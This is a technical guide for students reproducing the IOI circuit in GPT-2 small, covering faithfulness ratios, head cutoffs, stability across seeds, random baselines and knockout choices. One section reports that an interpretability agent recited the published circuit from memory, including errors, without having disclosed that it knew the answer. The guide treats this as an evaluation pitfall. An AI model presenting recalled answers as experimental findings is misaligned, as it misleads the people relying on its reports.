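| Sentence | Model | Circuit | Circuit's share | Circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 2.0 | 50% | −2.0 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% | +1.0 |
| Average | 2.25 | 1.75 | 175% | −0.5 |

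Dividing the average scores gives 78%, while averaging the two shares gives 175%. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores before dividing. Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the IOI circuit and got substantially higher figures when they calculated each sentence's share first. A student who calculates the shares first may report that a circuit outperforms the model when the published method would give a figure below 100%.

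Miller and colleagues also found that the shares for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few sentences had shares in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

The most extreme shares are less worrying than they look. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied a closely related measure and found that extreme values usually come from dividing by a number close to zero. When the full model scores the right answer only slightly above the wrong one, even a small error is a large percentage of that difference. The actual gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The pattern held for IOI and two other tasks in GPT-2 small.

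Students should therefore plot the gap for each sentence instead of the ratio. In the table, the average gap is −0.5, but the average absolute gap is 1.5. Only the second number shows that the circuit is wrong on both sentences.

Averaging over the two name orders hides a more systematic difference, since Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful when the repeated name came first. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every sentence by looking for the signals that make each head attend where it does. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell cleanly into two groups, one for each name order, with no clear subgroups for the 15 templates.

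Many of the signals were the same in both groups, but those reaching head 9.9 differed markedly. When the indirect object came second, several heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 used that mark to find it. When it came first, 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The same arrow into 9.9 can therefore be correct for both orders even if it represents a different mechanism in each.

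Wu and colleagues go further, finding that different templates activate different circuits, for IOI as well as other tasks. They doubt that anyone can find one circuit that covers every phrasing of a task. The two papers used different methods, so they may not disagree about the model itself. The easiest precaution for a student is to draw a separate map for each name order, then for a few templates, before pooling them.

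### Cutoffs and familiar heads

A path patching map gives every head a score, so the student has to choose a cutoff to decide which heads belong in the diagram. If the student chooses it after seeing the map, the published answer can influence the choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three heads score −0.30, −0.06 and −0.04, and only the first and third are in the published circuit. No single cutoff reproduces that circuit, but the student can still match it by calling the second head noise and the third "weak but significant".

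Some heads will also look promising by chance. If no head had any real effect and each score had a standard error of 0.02, the largest of 144 independent scores would typically be nearly three standard errors from zero, or about 0.06. To guard against this, the student can fix the cutoff in advance, choose heads using half of the sentences, and measure their effects on the other half.

Wang and colleagues report that the exact choice of the eight backup heads makes no significant difference to the circuit's behavior. A good faithfulness score therefore can't confirm that the cutoff selected the right eight.

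Students who know the answer also tend to stop looking for bugs once their map resembles it. They will debug a blank map, but they put one with head 9.9 near the top into the report without further checks. A program that never freezes anything is doing node patching, which picks out all the familiar heads in the first sweep, so it passes this informal test.

One remedy is for a classmate to hide the answer by shuffling the head numbers within each layer and keeping the key until the student has finished debugging, chosen a cutoff and drawn the diagram. Shuffling within layers preserves the checks that depend on layer order.

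### AI agents that already know the circuit

AI agents have the same problem. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads of six published circuits, including 18 heads from this one, and had it work out what each head does. The agent used attention patterns, node patching and projections onto the vocabulary, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones.

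Then they asked the model to say what it knew about the IOI circuit without running any experiments. It listed the classes with their layer and head numbers. Nothing in its earlier work had shown that it knew this. It hadn't said that it recognized the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the paper's terms.

The recited list also contained mistakes. It had five duplicate token heads, including 1.4 and 2.2, where the paper has three. A student who asks a chatbot for the expected result could spend hours trying to reproduce head 1.4.

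To test whether the agent was using the experimental results or remembering the answer, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled part made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply, so the agent did depend on the evidence. At lower noise levels, it could have stayed accurate either by remembering the answer or by picking out the real results despite the noise.

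Students can try a version of this on themselves by asking a classmate for several maps with the head numbers hidden, some real and some with the scores shuffled within each layer. If they can tell an equally convincing story about a shuffled map, the story didn't come from the data.

Published labels can be wrong too. Earlier work labeled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit a previous token head, but Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

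### Random circuits and swapped heads

A faithfulness score needs a baseline, and the simplest is a large set of random circuits with the same number of heads at the same positions. Most of them will probably score near zero because they lack at least one link in the chain, so beating them is only a first step.

A more demanding baseline randomizes only one class of heads. For example, the student could replace the eight backup heads with random heads from layers 9 to 11 and keep the other 18. If the random versions score as well as the original, the result supports those 18 heads but not the choice of backups.

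Haklay and colleagues propose a test for the head classes. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes, then used the average change in predictions as the distance between the two heads. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher means tighter and better separated groups, the published IOI classes scored 0.21 and random groupings about −0.28. The classes aren't arbitrary, but 0.21 is far from perfect separation.

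### Running the analysis again

A new seed gives the student new names, objects and counterfactuals. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small varies between prompts, often with a standard deviation of about half the mean. If a head's path patching score varies as much, the standard error is 10% of the score with 25 pairs of prompts and 3.5% with 200.

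Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and ran an automated circuit search each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts instead. They tentatively suggest 0.8 under resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Counting heads instead of connections, two 26-head diagrams that share 23 heads have an overlap of 23/29, or about 0.79, so replacing three heads is enough to fall just below that minimum.

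These figures count connections instead of heads, and they come from methods that estimate effects from gradients, which adds noise that real patching doesn't have. Hand-made path patching maps may be more stable, but a student can check a particular map only by repeating the work.

Even a search without random prompts can give different answers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reran ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one at a time, working backward through the model. Changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits. The two parallel circuits may explain why. Whichever circuit the search tests first looks unnecessary because the other still works, and once the first is removed, the second becomes essential. A student who prunes a diagram one head at a time should repeat the pruning in a different order.

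The faithfulness score also depends on the type of knockout. Miller and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by cutting connections instead of whole heads, by using activations from single sentences instead of averages, and by ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. When they cut connections at specific positions, the method that most closely matches the diagram, the median score was well over 100%. A student who reports "87% faithful" should therefore say which knockout produced the figure.

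### New prompts that should break the explanation

According to the diagram, the model finds the answer by detecting which name has occurred twice, so it should do worse when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the logit difference rose slightly to 3.64, so adding a sentence does not by itself explain the drop. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.

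Nainani and colleagues ran the *circuit* on similar prompts, with one or two extra mentions of the indirect object:

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| One extra mention | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra mentions | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The published circuit did far better than the model it was supposed to explain because of the knockout itself. In the diagram, the duplicate token heads act only at S2, so the test replaced their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages. This removed the information that "Mary" had also occurred twice, so the circuit easily predicted "Mary".

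Here the circuit beats the model because the experimenter gave it part of the answer by choosing which position to leave active. A student might mistake this result for a sign that the diagram has captured the essential mechanism without the noise.

When Nainani and colleagues repeated path patching on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. They had to add only 10 connections for the first variant and 20 for the second, all from the extra mentions. The list of heads therefore generalized better than the connections between them.

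Name order again affected the model's logit difference. With one extra mention, the difference averaged about 2, but it was 2.83 when the indirect object came first and 1.20 when the subject did.

Circuits can also generalize between two groups of prompts in only one direction. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studied larger models. In one set of its results, a circuit found on one name order scored 0.87 on that order and 0.54 on the other, while the circuit found on the second order scored above 0.9 on both. Students should therefore test the circuit found on each group of prompts on the other group.

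### Models whose circuit is known in advance

GPT-2 small has no known correct circuit to check a diagram against, but some models do. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so its users know exactly what the model computes. If patching code finds the wrong components in such a model, the code either has a bug or measures something other than what the student intended.

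Miller and colleagues give an example of the second possibility, a compiled model that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter *x*. It has two layers with one head each, and only the second head does anything. That head reads the tokens' positions directly from the input, so earlier researchers had counted the connection from the input to the head as part of the true circuit. Three automated search methods failed to recover that circuit fully.

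The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros removes the position information. The search methods used the first kind of replacement, but the answer key assumed the second. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Before blaming the code, a student should check that the program and the answer key use the same replacement.

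Compiled models are too small and simple to prepare students for backup heads. To create a test with a known answer in GPT-2 small itself, the student can set the query weights of head 9.9 to zero but leave its bias, so that the head has the same query for every prompt. With that query as the only receiver, all 144 senders must score exactly zero. A program that records the key, the value or the whole output by mistake will give some senders nonzero scores.

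### A second program

Agreement between two programs is good evidence that they are correct only if they don't share mistakes. Whoever writes the second program should work from the published algorithm without seeing the first, and both programs should use the same prompts and counterfactuals. Two maps can look alike even when the scores differ, so the comparison should check each head's score on each sentence. These scores should match within rounding error.

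Existing software can serve as the second program if it performs the same intervention. Miller and colleagues released AutoCircuit, a library for patching connections in TransformerLens models. It does edge patching, so a student has to freeze the MLPs before comparing results.

If the two programs disagree, the student can compare their activations layer by layer for one sentence and one sender. The first layer where they differ narrows the search to a few lines of code. If the programs agree, both authors may still have misread the algorithm in the same way, for example by leaving the later heads frozen in pass D.
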